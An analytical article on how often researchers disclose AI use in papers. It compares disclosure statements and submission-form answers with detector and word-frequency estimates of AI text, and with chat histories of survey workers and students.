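For ICLR papers, the model was also instructed to count statements that the authors had used no AI, so the 64% of submissions with a disclosure may include some denials. But 96.5% of the statements mention editing, so even if all the rest were denials, about 62% of submissions would still disclose some AI use.

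Almost all the survey's respondents worked or studied at universities, their average age was 27, and about half had less than a year's experience of reviewing papers. They may be typical of the people who write conference papers, but senior editors could expect different disclosures. The survey also let respondents skip a whole phase of research if they thought none of its tasks needed disclosure, and recorded the lowest rating for every task in that phase. This may have lowered the averages a little.

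Respondents cared about supervision as well as the task. When the author did most of the work and checked the AI closely, ratings fell by 0.44 points on average. If the same drop applies to code, a program that an agent wrote and the author carefully reviewed would score about 2.5, halfway between "rarely" and "sometimes" needed. The proposed standard is stricter, since it requires disclosure even when the author has checked the result.

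Authors and readers also disagreed about which details to disclose. Most respondents (71%) wanted authors to state that they take responsibility for the work, but only 23% of disclosures at ICLR and 2% at EMNLP did so. Nearly half of those at ICLR listed tasks done without AI, which respondents considered the least necessary detail. Yet without such a list, readers can't tell from a disclosure whether authors did a task without AI or used AI and didn't mention it. Respondents may have undervalued the list because they were thinking about a single paper, where it would mostly confirm what they already assumed.

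### The same statement in 95 papers

Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions. It includes most of what their respondents wanted: it names the tasks AI was used for, rules out others and accepts responsibility. The submissions did not share authors, although the researchers first suspected they did. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified the statement as AI-generated. Mohapatra and Pruthi suspect that such disclosures are performative, satisfying the policy without informing anyone.

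A copied statement can still be true. Thousands of papers include the sentence "The authors declare no conflict of interest", and it is accurate whenever the authors have none. Nearly every disclosure at ICLR mentions editing, so a standard paragraph about editing will often be true too.

The paragraph describes the AI's help as "sentence rephrasing, grammar checking, and enhancing the overall flow of the text" in various sections, but it gives no quantities, so it can be true of very different papers. If two papers have 400 sentences each, one author might ask a chatbot to rephrase ten awkward sentences while the other has it rephrase all 400. Both could honestly include the paragraph, although a reader collecting human-written text would want to keep the first paper and perhaps discard the second.

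The copied denials deserve more suspicion than the copied admission. An author who pastes the paragraph to satisfy a requirement may check that the part about polishing fits but not consider each denial, and so sign a false statement unknowingly. Mohapatra and Pruthi had no record of how the 95 papers were produced, so nobody knows how many of the denials are wrong.

ICLR's example disclosure for 2027 closely resembles a proposed template with blanks. Authors list the required tasks for which they used AI, those for which they didn't, and those that don't apply to the paper. This is harder to copy blindly than a finished paragraph, and it makes a missing task easier to notice. It still doesn't show how much AI contributed to each task. One of ICLR's required tasks is to "design or provide feedback on research methodology or experiments", so an author whose chatbot designed the whole study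 can write the same thing as an author whose chatbot commented on a finished plan.

### Do vague rules cause the silence?

Publishers defend AI declarations as part of ordinary scientific honesty. Authors already describe their methods and acknowledge other people's work, so Weaver and colleagues consider it logical to declare AI use too. Readers who know that AI classified the interviews or cleaned the data can look for the errors it tends to make. Elsevier says declarations support trust and help authors comply with AI tools' terms of use. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that a declaration may also protect the author, as evidence of what the AI did if a detector later wrongly flags the paper.

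Readers need different information depending on how they use a disclosure. A reader checking the results needs to know how AI was used in the data and analysis, but may not care who corrected the punctuation. Someone assigning credit needs to know where the ideas came from. If a rule only requires authors to disclose "AI use," they have to guess which of these readers they are writing for and which details matter.

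Avi Staiman, who runs a company that helps researchers publish in English, argues in the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that authors stay silent about AI use partly because the rules are unclear and inconsistent. Authors don't know whether to report that they used AI to search for literature or that a chatbot suggested their research question. One researcher told him that he reports AI use only for tasks he could not have done himself, a distinction that no rule in the table makes. Some authors may not know they are using AI, because software companies have built it into search tools and word processors.

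Staiman's own account of the rules illustrates the confusion. He writes that ACM wants authors to submit all their AI chats related to the research, but the ACM passage that Mohapatra and Pruthi quote suggests only a sentence in the acknowledgments. STM, a publishers' association, acknowledges in a report on types of AI use, reposted by Library Learning Space, that publisher guidelines have not kept pace with the technology and that authors are unsure what they must declare.

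Vague rules are therefore a plausible cause of nondisclosure, but not necessarily the main one. Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers, puts fear of being judged first, though he relies on what they tell him rather than on a count of their reasons. Authors who fear judgment also have a motive to say the rules were unclear. And some rules are clear about what to disclose. ICLR 2026's rule that "Any use of an LLM must be disclosed" leaves little room for misunderstanding, yet Mohapatra and Pruthi found no disclosure in more than a third of submissions. Some of those authors may have used no AI, and others may have thought the rule too sweeping to apply to a spelling check.

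A journal could test whether authors underreport AI use because they misunderstand the question or because they are hiding it. It would randomly give some authors an open question about AI use and others a list of specific tasks to tick, with the same assurances about how editors will use the answers. The list should increase reporting among authors who would misunderstand the open question, but it gives those hiding AI use no new reason to admit it.

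More precise wording will help only if people agree on what it should require. The proposed standard has authors consider what a peer would need to know, but the 109 peers in the survey disagreed, and Mohapatra and Pruthi called the variation surprisingly high. The average rating for code, figures and drafting was about 3, from which an author can conclude only that disclosure is sometimes needed. With ICLR's fixed list, authors don't have to guess what peers would need to know, but someone has to revise the list as new uses appear. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), the group behind the proposed standard plans to refine a draft, the "Vancouver Standard", between late 2026 and early 2027.

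## Disclosed use compared with AI text detected in papers

To calculate the reporting rate for published papers, researchers need to know how many were written with AI's help, which they usually estimate from the text. Some run a detector on each paper and count those it flags, while others measure how the vocabulary of thousands of papers has shifted since ChatGPT came out. By either method, far more papers show signs of AI use than disclose it. The gap comes partly from authors who don't disclose their AI use, and partly from detector errors and disclosure statements that researchers didn't find.

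### How a detector scores one paper

Developers typically train a detector on two sets of texts, one written by people and one by AI. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained one detector for British documents and one for Swedish. For each language, they took 1,400 texts that politicians had published before chatbots were widely used. They had a language model summarise each text and then, in a new session, write a full text from the summary. The two sets covered the same subjects, so the detector could not tell them apart by topic.

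The software then learns which words are more common in each set. In the simplest kind of detector, each word in a new text adds or subtracts points, and the total is converted to a probability that AI wrote the text. The developer chooses a threshold above which the detector flags a text. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text.

A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI-assisted texts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of human texts that it doesn't flag. Researchers can measure specificity on old texts that they kept out of the training data, as Suvanto and colleagues did with documents from 2021 and most of 2022. Any flag on such a text is almost certainly a mistake. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the AI texts used in training are often written entirely by AI, whereas real authors may have a chatbot edit only a few paragraphs.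 A detector may therefore catch nearly all fully AI-written texts but miss most of the lightly edited ones.

### When a small error rate matters

The flagged papers are the AI-assisted papers that the detector catches plus the human papers that it flags by mistake. As an equation, the flagged share is sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share). Solving for the true share gives the usual correction:

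true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged 195 (2.7%) as more than 10% AI-generated. It also flagged between 0% and 2.2% of the articles published each month before AI writing tools became popular, most of them probably by mistake. The table applies the correction with a sensitivity of 90%, a value chosen only for illustration.

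| Human papers flagged by mistake | True share, whole period | Flags that are wrong, whole period | True share, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% | 12.6% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 36% | 11.6% |
| 2% | 0.8% | 74% | 10.6% |

If the detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written papers, about three-quarters of its flags over the whole period are false. The same error rate hardly changes the estimate for March 2025, when the detector flagged 11.3% of articles. False positives matter most when few papers contain AI text, because almost all papers are then human-written and could be wrongly flagged.

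A detector's sensitivity matters more once AI text is common. Fifteen of the articles disclosed using a language model to help with the writing, and the detector flagged six of them. If its sensitivity were 40% and it wrongly flagged 1% of human papers, the true share of papers with AI text in March 2025 would be 26%, more than twice the flagged share. Wolfrath and colleagues sensibly did not calibrate the detector on these articles, since there were only 15 and some may have contained less than 10% AI text.

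Other detectors produce fewer false positives. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale tested manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). Their detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts (0.22%) submitted from 2021 to September 2022, and 2,749 of 11,959 (23%) in 2024. If the false positive rate was still no higher than 0.22% in 2024, at most 26 of the 2,749 flags were wrong. The rate may have risen a little, since people who read a lot of chatbot prose may have started to write like it, and testing on older abstracts can't detect those errors.

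### Estimating the share in a whole collection

Researchers can also estimate how much AI text a collection contains without judging any single paper. Suppose the word "crucial" appears in 10 of every 1,000 sentences that people write and in 40 of every 1,000 that AI has rewritten. If it appears in 16 of every 1,000 sentences in this year's papers, AI has rewritten about 20% of all the sentences in those papers, because 80% of 10 plus 20% of 40 is 16.

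Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, estimated the share of AI text from the frequencies of many words at once. They measured word frequencies in papers from 2020 and in versions produced by a language model, and found the mixture of the two that made the words in each month's papers most probable. To test the method, they mixed human and AI sentences from 2022, with known AI shares of up to 25%. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true share.

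An error of that size matters for low estimates. In November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, the method already estimated the AI share of sentences at 2.4 to 3.4% in four of the collections. By September 2024, the estimated share of sentences in abstracts was 22.5% in computer science, 7.7% in mathematics and 8.9% in the *Nature* family of journals. Liang and colleagues aimed to count only changes more substantial than spelling and grammar corrections.

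In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray (2025) instead estimated the share of papers in which AI was involved. He searched a database of full texts for papers with at least two of eight words that chatbots use unusually often, such as "crucial" and "pivotal". Before 2023, the frequency of such papers had never grown by more than 11.5% in a year. At that rate, there would have been about 849,000 of them in 2024, but there were 1.58 million. The surplus of 731,000 is 12% of that year's papers. Other combinations of words gave surpluses as low as 2.4%, while papers containing the words "red", "blue" or "yellow" showed almost no surplus. Gray concludes that AI was probably involved in at least 10% of papers.

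The surplus can miss AI-assisted papers that lack the chosen words, and it can include authors who picked up the words from other people's papers. But the timing leaves little doubt that writing changed after chatbots arrived. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) compared word use in 1.8 million engineering articles with the earlier trend. In abstracts, 31 words associated with chatbots appeared 82% more often than the trend predicted, while four equally formal control words appeared 16% less often. When Cokyasar repeated the comparison as if ChatGPT had come out in 2018, 2019 or 2020, the excess was only 4 to 7%.

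But the word lists go out of date. In the second half of 2025, the frequency of "additionally" in the engineering abstracts fell by 28% and that of "showcase" by 34%, while that of "robust" rose by 32%. Newer chatbots may write differently, or authors may delete words that have become known as signs of AI writing. An estimate based on an old list could therefore fall while AI use was rising.

### Testing the ratio of 40 to 1

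The best-known comparison of AI text with disclosures is He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), published in *PNAS* in 2026. They examined the AI policies of 5,114 journals and estimated the share of AI text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. They also searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (0.1%) disclosed using AI for writing. For the first quarter of 2025, they report an AI share about 40 times the disclosure rate.

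The disclosure rate that quarter was 0.43%, so the AI share must have been about 17%. This is a share of text, not of papers. He and Bu applied the method of Liang and colleagues to the adjectives in abstracts, and it estimates how much of a group's text comes from AI without identifying any paper as AI-assisted. However, they interpret the 40 to 1 ratio to mean that one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical evidence of it, and Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) repeats this interpretation. If AI wrote half of the sentences in each assisted abstract, 17% of the text would mean 34% of the papers, and the ratio would be about 80 to 1.

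Other problems make the ratio too high. If the method also finds 3% AI text where there is none, as it did for Liang and colleagues, the ratio drops to about 33 to 1. More importantly, He and Bu probably missed many disclosures. They report statements from the methods and acknowledgments sections, but by their own count, the second most common place journals ask for the statement is a section just before the references. A few journals collect it only in a cover letter or on the submission form, where readers never see it.

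The supplement shows that their program also looked for a separate AI declaration, but only under headings in which "AI" comes before "declaration", "statement" or "disclosure". The program could therefore have missed statements under headings that begin "Declaration of generative AI", because "AI" comes after "declaration".

He and Bu's full texts were also not typical of the papers whose abstracts they used to estimate the AI share. Open-access papers were easier to download, and 67% of the full texts came from journals in which more than three-quarters of the articles are free to read, compared with 27% of the whole collection. Only 4,513 of the full texts were from 2025, so the 0.43% is based on at most 19 disclosures. With so few, chance alone could have produced a ratio of 40 if the true ratio was anywhere from about 25 to 70.

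Cokyasar avoided most of these problems by drawing articles at random, including subscription-only ones, and reading the disclosure statements to check them. In a sample of 12,866 engineering articles, the share disclosing AI help with writing rose from zero before 2023 to 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. If 17% of the text in engineering papers came from AI, that figure would be less than five times the 2025 disclosure rate.

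The 40 to 1 ratio is therefore too uncertain to quote as a fact about authors. The true ratio could be near 5 to 1 or near 80 to 1, depending on which correction matters most. Even at 5 to 1, about four in five AI-assisted papers would have no disclosure that a reader could find.

### When journals ask every author

In April 2024, the medical publisher BMJ Group began requiring authors to say whether they had used AI, so researchers could count their answers instead of searching papers for disclosure statements. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined the answers for 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the publisher's journals by November. Only 1,431 (5.7%) disclosed AI use, and 87% of those mentioned improving the writing.

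The figures of 31.0% for Europe and 1.0% for Oceania in their report are probably shares of all disclosures. They can't be disclosure rates, because 31% of the European manuscripts would be more than the total number of disclosures. If they are shares, about 6.8% of European manuscripts and 2.0% of those from Oceania disclosed AI use, which fits the odds ratio of 3.6 in the same report.

The JAMA Network, another group of medical journals, has asked a similar question since 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) submitted to 13 journals. The rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

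Both groups suspect under-reporting. EASE's *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026) contrasts the BMJ result with earlier figures of 28 to 76%. However, the surveys that AlFayyad and colleagues cite asked researchers about their general use of AI, not their use in a single manuscript. Most people in a group can have used AI at some point even though it contributed to very little of their work, as the chat histories of online workers showed.

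The AACR data are a better comparison because they cover individual manuscripts from the same year. The detector flagged 23% of those manuscripts' abstracts in 2024, four times the disclosure rate at BMJ journals. Cancer researchers may use AI more than other medical researchers, but they would have to use it far more to explain the difference. Evanko and Di Natale don't report how many AACR authors disclosed AI use, so we can't tell from their results how many of the flagged authors didn't disclose it.

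Wolfrath and colleagues compared disclosures with detector results article by article. Of the 195 articles that the detector flagged in *JAMA Network Open*, only six (3%) disclosed AI help with the writing. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about 71 of the 195 flags were wrong, and the six disclosures make up about 5% of the rest. If it wrongly flagged 2%, they make up 12%. Some of the flagged articles also predate the journal's disclosure rule.

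Comparing the two JAMA studies suggests that many disclosures never reach readers. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of the manuscripts they submitted to *JAMA Network Open*, but Wolfrath and colleagues found only 15 published disclosures, about 0.4% of the articles published since September 2023 if the journal's output was steady. Part of this tenfold difference arises because Wolfrath's team counted only help with writing and searched for a short list of tool names. Editors may also have accepted a smaller share of the papers that declared AI use, and some of the published papers were written before the rule. But if the journal did not print every declaration, searches of published papers will miss some authors who disclosed their AI use.

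### Why the rates run from 0.1% to 64%

Disclosure rates in other studies of published papers fall between those of He and Bu and those of BMJ. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found disclosure statements in 51 of 2,046 articles (2.5%), and *Lexical Diffusion* found them in 28 of 633 articles (4.4%) in an ophthalmology journal. The rate is much higher in economics working papers, which are drafts circulated before publication. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, found that about one in five from July to October 2026 disclosed AI use.

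Gray's search of Web of Science, a database of journal articles, found the lowest disclosure rate. In August 2024 the database listed 1,221 papers with a disclosure, and a year later it listed 4,647. The later count included 1,551 articles from 2024, about 0.06% of the roughly 2.6 million from that year.

| Papers | Period | What was counted | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science articles | 2024 | Statements found in a database | 0.06% |
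| Journals in many fields | 2023 to 2025 | Statements about writing, found by a program | 0.1% |
| JAMA Network submissions | 2023 to 2025 | Answers to a question for every author | 2.7% |
| Engineering articles | 2025 | Statements about writing, in a random sample | 3.7% |
| BMJ Group submissions | 2024 | Answers to a compulsory question | 5.7% |
| Economics working papers | July to October 2026 | Statements about any AI use | About 20% |
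| EMNLP papers | 2025 | Checklist answers or statements | 40% |
| ICLR submissions | 2026 | Statements about any AI use | 64% |

Comparisons within the same field or journal show how much each difference between the rows could matter. In *JAMA Network Open*, the rate of disclosed use was about ten times higher on the submission form than in print. Across the JAMA journals, it rose 2.6-fold in 20 months.

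Cokyasar also found that disclosure rates depend on how publishers ask. In 2025, 7.0% of the engineering articles from Elsevier carried a disclosure, compared with 2.2% at MDPI (another large publisher), 1.4% at two others and none at two more. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript. Elsevier's authors probably don't use AI more than MDPI's do, because He and Bu estimated a lower AI share for Elsevier's papers across all fields.

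Multiplying 0.1% by the factors of 10, 2.6 and about 3 gives roughly 8%. This estimate is rough because each factor comes from a different setting, but it suggests that the way researchers count, the date and the request itself account for much of the range. Differences in actual AI use may explain the rest. Liang and colleagues estimated almost three times as much AI text in computer science abstracts as in mathematics abstracts, and the ICLR figure that Mohapatra and Pruthi report includes help with code and research as well as writing.

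### Whether policies change AI use

He and Bu found that AI text increased about equally fast in journals with and without an AI policy. Average monthly growth on a logarithmic scale was 0.042 with a policy and 0.059 without one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) takes this as a sign that authors are ignoring the disclosure requirements.

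AI text increased as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one, but this doesn't show that authors ignored the policies. Of the 3,585 journals with a policy, 3,556 allow AI and ask authors to disclose it, and only 27 prohibit it, so AI text could have increased just as fast even if every author had obeyed. The comparison shows that asking for disclosure doesn't discourage AI use, which it wasn't intended to do.

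He and Bu's data provide little evidence on whether the policies increase disclosure. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with a policy, and about 70% of the journals had one, so there is no obvious effect. But He and Bu don't report how many of the full texts came from those journals, and they classified the policies in 2025 without knowing when each had taken effect, so some of the papers may have appeared before their journal had a policy. Cokyasar's comparison of publishers, however, suggests that a separate declaration prompts more authors to disclose.

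Bans may reduce AI use only briefly. In late 2023, the AACR's journals prohibited reviewers from using AI. The number of reviews that the detector flagged then fell from 46 to 34 in a quarter, before beginning to rise again. This is a drop of 26%, not the more than 50% that Evanko and Di Natale report, and it is small enough to be due to chance.

### From a missing statement to a dishonest author

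According to He and Bu, authors may leave AI use undisclosed out of caution, because they fear that editors and reviewers will think less of their work. Many readers instead take the gap between detected AI text and disclosures as proof of dishonesty. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, compares nondisclosure to hiding a conflict of interest. "I would describe it as a lie," he says in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*.

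We can call a missing disclosure statement a lie only if we assume that AI helped write the paper, the author responsible for disclosure knew this, the rule covered this kind of help, the author understood the rule, and they did not disclose the help anywhere.

False positives are a reason to doubt that AI helped with a flagged paper, but a weaker one now than when few papers contained AI text. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written papers, about one in twelve of its flags in *JAMA Network Open* in March 2025 would have been wrong. False positives on that scale can't explain the gap between disclosed and detected use, but they are common enough that a flag alone doesn't justify accusing a particular author.

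The author who fills in the form may not know how the others used AI. The BMJ manuscripts had almost nine authors on average. If each author independently had a 1% chance of adding a disclosure, 1% of single-author papers would have one, and so would almost 9% of nine-author papers. AlFayyad and colleagues found instead that each extra author lowered the odds of disclosure by about 1%. Fourie's data also contradict the idea that each author independently adds to the chance of disclosure. Submitting authors may be reporting their own AI use without asking their colleagues, although large teams may also use AI less.

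Exemptions for editing could account for much more of the gap. Evanko and Di Natale's detector could not distinguish text that AI had written from text that it had translated or edited. Some rules require disclosure only for text that AI wrote. The AACR's *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025), which apply to conference abstracts rather than journal manuscripts, require it when AI produces "new text or other material." An author who had a chatbot polish every sentence could set off the detector without breaking such a rule. But exemptions can't excuse every author who didn't disclose, because many journals have none. Most BMJ authors who disclosed AI use mentioned using it to improve their writing, so plenty of authors think that editing should be disclosed.

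Unclear disclosure rules excuse authors who misread them, but not those who understood them and kept quiet out of fear. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that journals don't say how a disclosure will affect their judgment of the paper. Still, an author who stays silent to avoid a lower score is hiding AI use, and Glynn is right that "cautious" is too kind a word for that. He proposes ending the exemption for "light editing" so that nobody can claim to have misunderstood the rules.

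Finally, an author may have disclosed AI use on a form or in a cover letter that readers can't see. Counts of published papers, such as those by He and Bu and by Wolfrath and colleagues, would miss these disclosures, but the BMJ figures would include them because they come from the submissions themselves.

Authors' own accounts are stronger evidence of undisclosed AI use than detector results, which can include false positives. According to Gray, researchers in a 2025 Springer Nature survey said they had not disclosed about half of their AI use. Among doctoral students and other early-career researchers, the undisclosed share was more than three-quarters. Some of this use may not have required disclosure.

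Gray also points out that authors began to avoid some typical chatbot words in the spring of 2024, soon after researchers publicised them, while lesser-known ones kept spreading. Some authors may have been hiding their AI use, but others may just have learned that "delve" was bad style. The gap is therefore good evidence that most authors who use AI for writing don't visibly disclose it, but it doesn't show how many of them meant to deceive anyone.

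### What detectors can't show

Detectors give little information about how much of a paper came from AI. Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that 12.4% of the biomedical papers in a 2025 sample had at least one passage that a detector classified as AI-written. This figure counts a paper with one such passage the same as a paper that a chatbot wrote entirely. Estimates of the AI share of a whole collection don't show how the AI text is distributed among the papers. A share of 20% could mean that AI wrote a fifth of the papers or a fifth of every paper.

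Cokyasar's data suggest that many authors in engineering changed their writing. The share of abstracts with none of the 31 marker words fell from 67% before ChatGPT to 46% afterwards. But in 2024, the AACR's detector flagged 23% of abstracts and only 10% of methods sections, so judging whole papers by their abstracts will probably overestimate AI's share of the text.

Detectors also miss help with ideas, analysis and code that leaves no trace in the prose. Such help seems to be common in economics. About four in five of the disclosures Fourie could classify mentioned work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, and most of the others were only about writing.

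Fourie also ran a detector on the introduction and part of the main text of the same working papers. It flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight of the flagged papers had disclosed any. That works out to about 600 papers with only a disclosure and 700 with only a flag for every 100 with both. A researcher relying on disclosures alone would find half of these 1,400 papers, and one relying on the detector alone would find 57%, including any it flagged by mistake.

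## Self-reports compared with chat histories and activity logs

Chat histories and other logs can reveal AI help that detectors miss. Few researchers have compared people's accounts of their AI use with such records, but many have made the same comparison for phone and social media use.

### Phones and social media

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that both logged people's digital media use and asked them about it. Across 66 comparisons with about 52,000 participants, the correlation between logged and reported use was 0.38, so people's answers accounted for only about 14% of the variation in their logged use. Only three of 49 average self-reports came within 5% of the logged average. Of the other 46, half were too high and half were too low.

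Parry and colleagues point out that people use media in many short bursts, often while doing something else, which makes the time they spend hard to estimate. People often use chatbots the same way, so we should expect large errors in both directions, even from people with no reason to misreport.

People report their activity more accurately when the question covers a recent, specific period. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, an app logged an average of 1.64 hours of social media use among 495 adolescents. When asked just after the tracking ended, they reported an average of 1.63 hours, but their answers about the past year averaged 1.44 hours. Some of that difference may be a real change in their habits, and an accurate average can hide large individual errors. Still, the result supports asking people about AI use soon after they finish the work.

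### Online workers and their ChatGPT histories

The largest comparison for AI is Sehgal and colleagues' study of Prolific, a platform where researchers pay people to take part in online studies. In July 2026, they asked 504 workers whether they had ever used ChatGPT or another AI tool to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The list experiment, with another 1,996 workers, gave an estimate of 14.2%.

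The researchers also obtained ChatGPT histories from 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week. They matched chat times with the workers' records of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. They counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT had supplied content that could answer any part of the study.

By this measure, 279 of the 408 workers (68.4%) had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but on only 7,100 submissions (1.0%) in total. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and only 13.5% of workers had used ChatGPT on at least 2% of their submissions.

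We can't compare the 68.4% directly with the survey's 11.3%, because the survey included people who rarely or never use ChatGPT. About 63% of the surveyed workers used it at least weekly. If 68.4% of those weekly users had used it on a study, and none of the other workers had used AI on one, then 43% of all surveyed workers would have used AI on a study. Only about a quarter of that 43% would have admitted it.

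The real gap could be wider, because the survey question also covered other AI tools, as well as help such as rewording a worker's own answer, which the researchers did not count in the histories. The gap could also be narrower, because the donors averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and people who have completed fewer studies have had fewer chances to use AI on one.

### How far to trust the 68%

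With so many submissions per worker, even a very accurate classifier could wrongly flag many people. If it wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unassisted submissions, a worker with 1,750 of them would have a 58% chance of at least one false flag. The share of all workers wrongly flagged would be lower, perhaps two in five, because a minority of workers made most of the submissions. The same error rate would add only 0.05 percentage points to the estimate that 1% of submissions were assisted.

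The appendix shows that the classifier, a language model, had fewer chances to make errors than this calculation assumes. It examined only the 12,564 submissions during which the worker messaged ChatGPT. These came from 325 workers, so it could not have wrongly flagged any of the other 83.

But the classifier also made more errors on the submissions it did examine. The lead author labelled 100 of them by hand and agreed with the classifier on 88. The appendix doesn't give the number of false positives among the 12 disagreements. If there were 6, and about half of the 100 submissions were unassisted, the classifier wrongly flagged 6 of about 50 unassisted submissions, or 12%. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 750 submissions in total, or 0.1% of all submissions, twice the rate in the example.

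The 1% estimate would hardly change, because the classifier would have missed about as many assisted submissions as it wrongly flagged. The 68.4% figure is less reliable, because if the errors were independent, a worker who chatted with ChatGPT during ten studies but never got an answer from it would have a 72% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

If flagging errors explained the whole gap between the survey and the histories, only 18% of weekly users would have used AI on a study, and about 206 of the 279 flagged workers would have been flagged by mistake. This seems unlikely, but the validation can't rule it out because it checked single submissions, not whether each flagged worker had used AI at least once. Many workers therefore probably failed to report AI use, but the data don't show whether they were a large majority of those who had used it.

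### Forgetting or hiding

If embarrassment explained the 32-point gap between 11.3% and 43%, the list experiment should have produced a much higher figure than the direct question. The difference was 2.9 percentage points. Given the margins of error, it could plausibly be as large as 8, which is still only a quarter of the gap. The result doesn't rule out hiding, since workers who feared losing access to paid studies may have distrusted the list experiment too.

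Forgetting is a better explanation for much of the gap. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. Someone who did this a few times in 1,750 studies over several years could easily forget it. Researchers also approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, so workers seldom had a rejection to remind them.

Workers who used ChatGPT regularly would be more likely to remember. The 13.5% of weekly users who had it help with at least 2% of their submissions would make up about 9% of all surveyed workers, close to the 11.3% who said yes. We would expect this if regular users said yes and occasional users had forgotten, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

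Some workers may also have understood the question differently. Sehgal and colleagues counted AI help whether or not the study allowed it, but a worker told to use ChatGPT for a study might not think of this as using AI "to help".

The survey and the histories came from separately recruited groups, so nobody can compare a person's answer with their own history. Researchers could make that comparison by asking the donors the survey question. If forgetting is the main cause, the denials should come mostly from people whose assisted submissions were few and long ago. If fear is the main cause, people who broke a study's rules by using AI should deny it more often than people who used it equally often with permission.

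### Denials at the end of a survey

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked people at the end of a survey about any use of AI in answering it, so they had almost no time to forget. The 250 participants answered questions about drones in the summer of 2025, on either Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), another platform for paid online tasks. The researchers told them in the consent form that the page would record their typing and clicks, and promised in the question about AI that their answer would not affect their pay.

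None of the 150 Prolific participants said they had used AI. On MTurk, 38.8% did, which corresponds to 19 of the 49 people in the version of the survey that allowed pasting. Xu and Malkin also flagged anyone who copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, as well as anyone who pasted about as often as there were open-ended questions. We can work out from their percentages how the flags compare with the answers:

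| Platform | Participants | Flagged for pasting | Flagged and admitted AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 150 | 5 | 0 |
| MTurk, pasting allowed | 49 | 39 | 17 |

Every Prolific participant denied using AI, including the roughly 3% who were flagged for it. When AI use is rare, a survey can therefore come close to the true overall rate even if no AI user answers truthfully.

On MTurk, 22 of the 39 flagged participants denied using AI and 17 admitted it. Two of the ten participants who weren't flagged also said they had used it. With so few people, the difference between the groups could be due to chance, so some participants may have been clicking at random, and the admissions may not mean much either. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some of them were working together.

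Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of AI use. Their rules would flag someone who wrote every answer in a word processor and pasted it in, and would miss someone who retyped a chatbot's answer. One participant left unusually clear evidence by pasting the words "Ask ChatGPT", which come from a button in ChatGPT's interface, and deleting them before submitting. If most of the flags were correct, forgetting can't explain the denials. The question covered any AI help with filling out the survey, so people who pasted in whole answers are also unlikely to have misunderstood it.

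### What students said and what their chats contained

The closest comparison for written work is in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* by Contractor and Reyes (2026). They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use AI and had a ChatGPT account that the researchers had set up. About a week later, the students reported what they had used AI for.

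The students' reports of whether they had used AI were close to the logs. Permission to use AI raised the share of users by 61 percentage points according to the students and by 66 according to the accounts. The reports of what they had used it for were less accurate:

| Purpose | Students who reported it | Students whose chats contained it | Reported share as a proportion of logged share |
|---|---|---|---|
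| Explaining concepts | 46% | 56% | 82% |
| Drafting text | 17% | 29% | 59% |
| Editing text | 14% | 23% | 61% |

These are totals for the group, so they don't show how many students left out a use or claimed one that wasn't in their chats. A language model sorted the chats by purpose, and it may have labeled a chat as drafting when the student considered it an explanation. For example, a student who pasted the essay question into ChatGPT and read the reply may remember doing so to learn about the topic.

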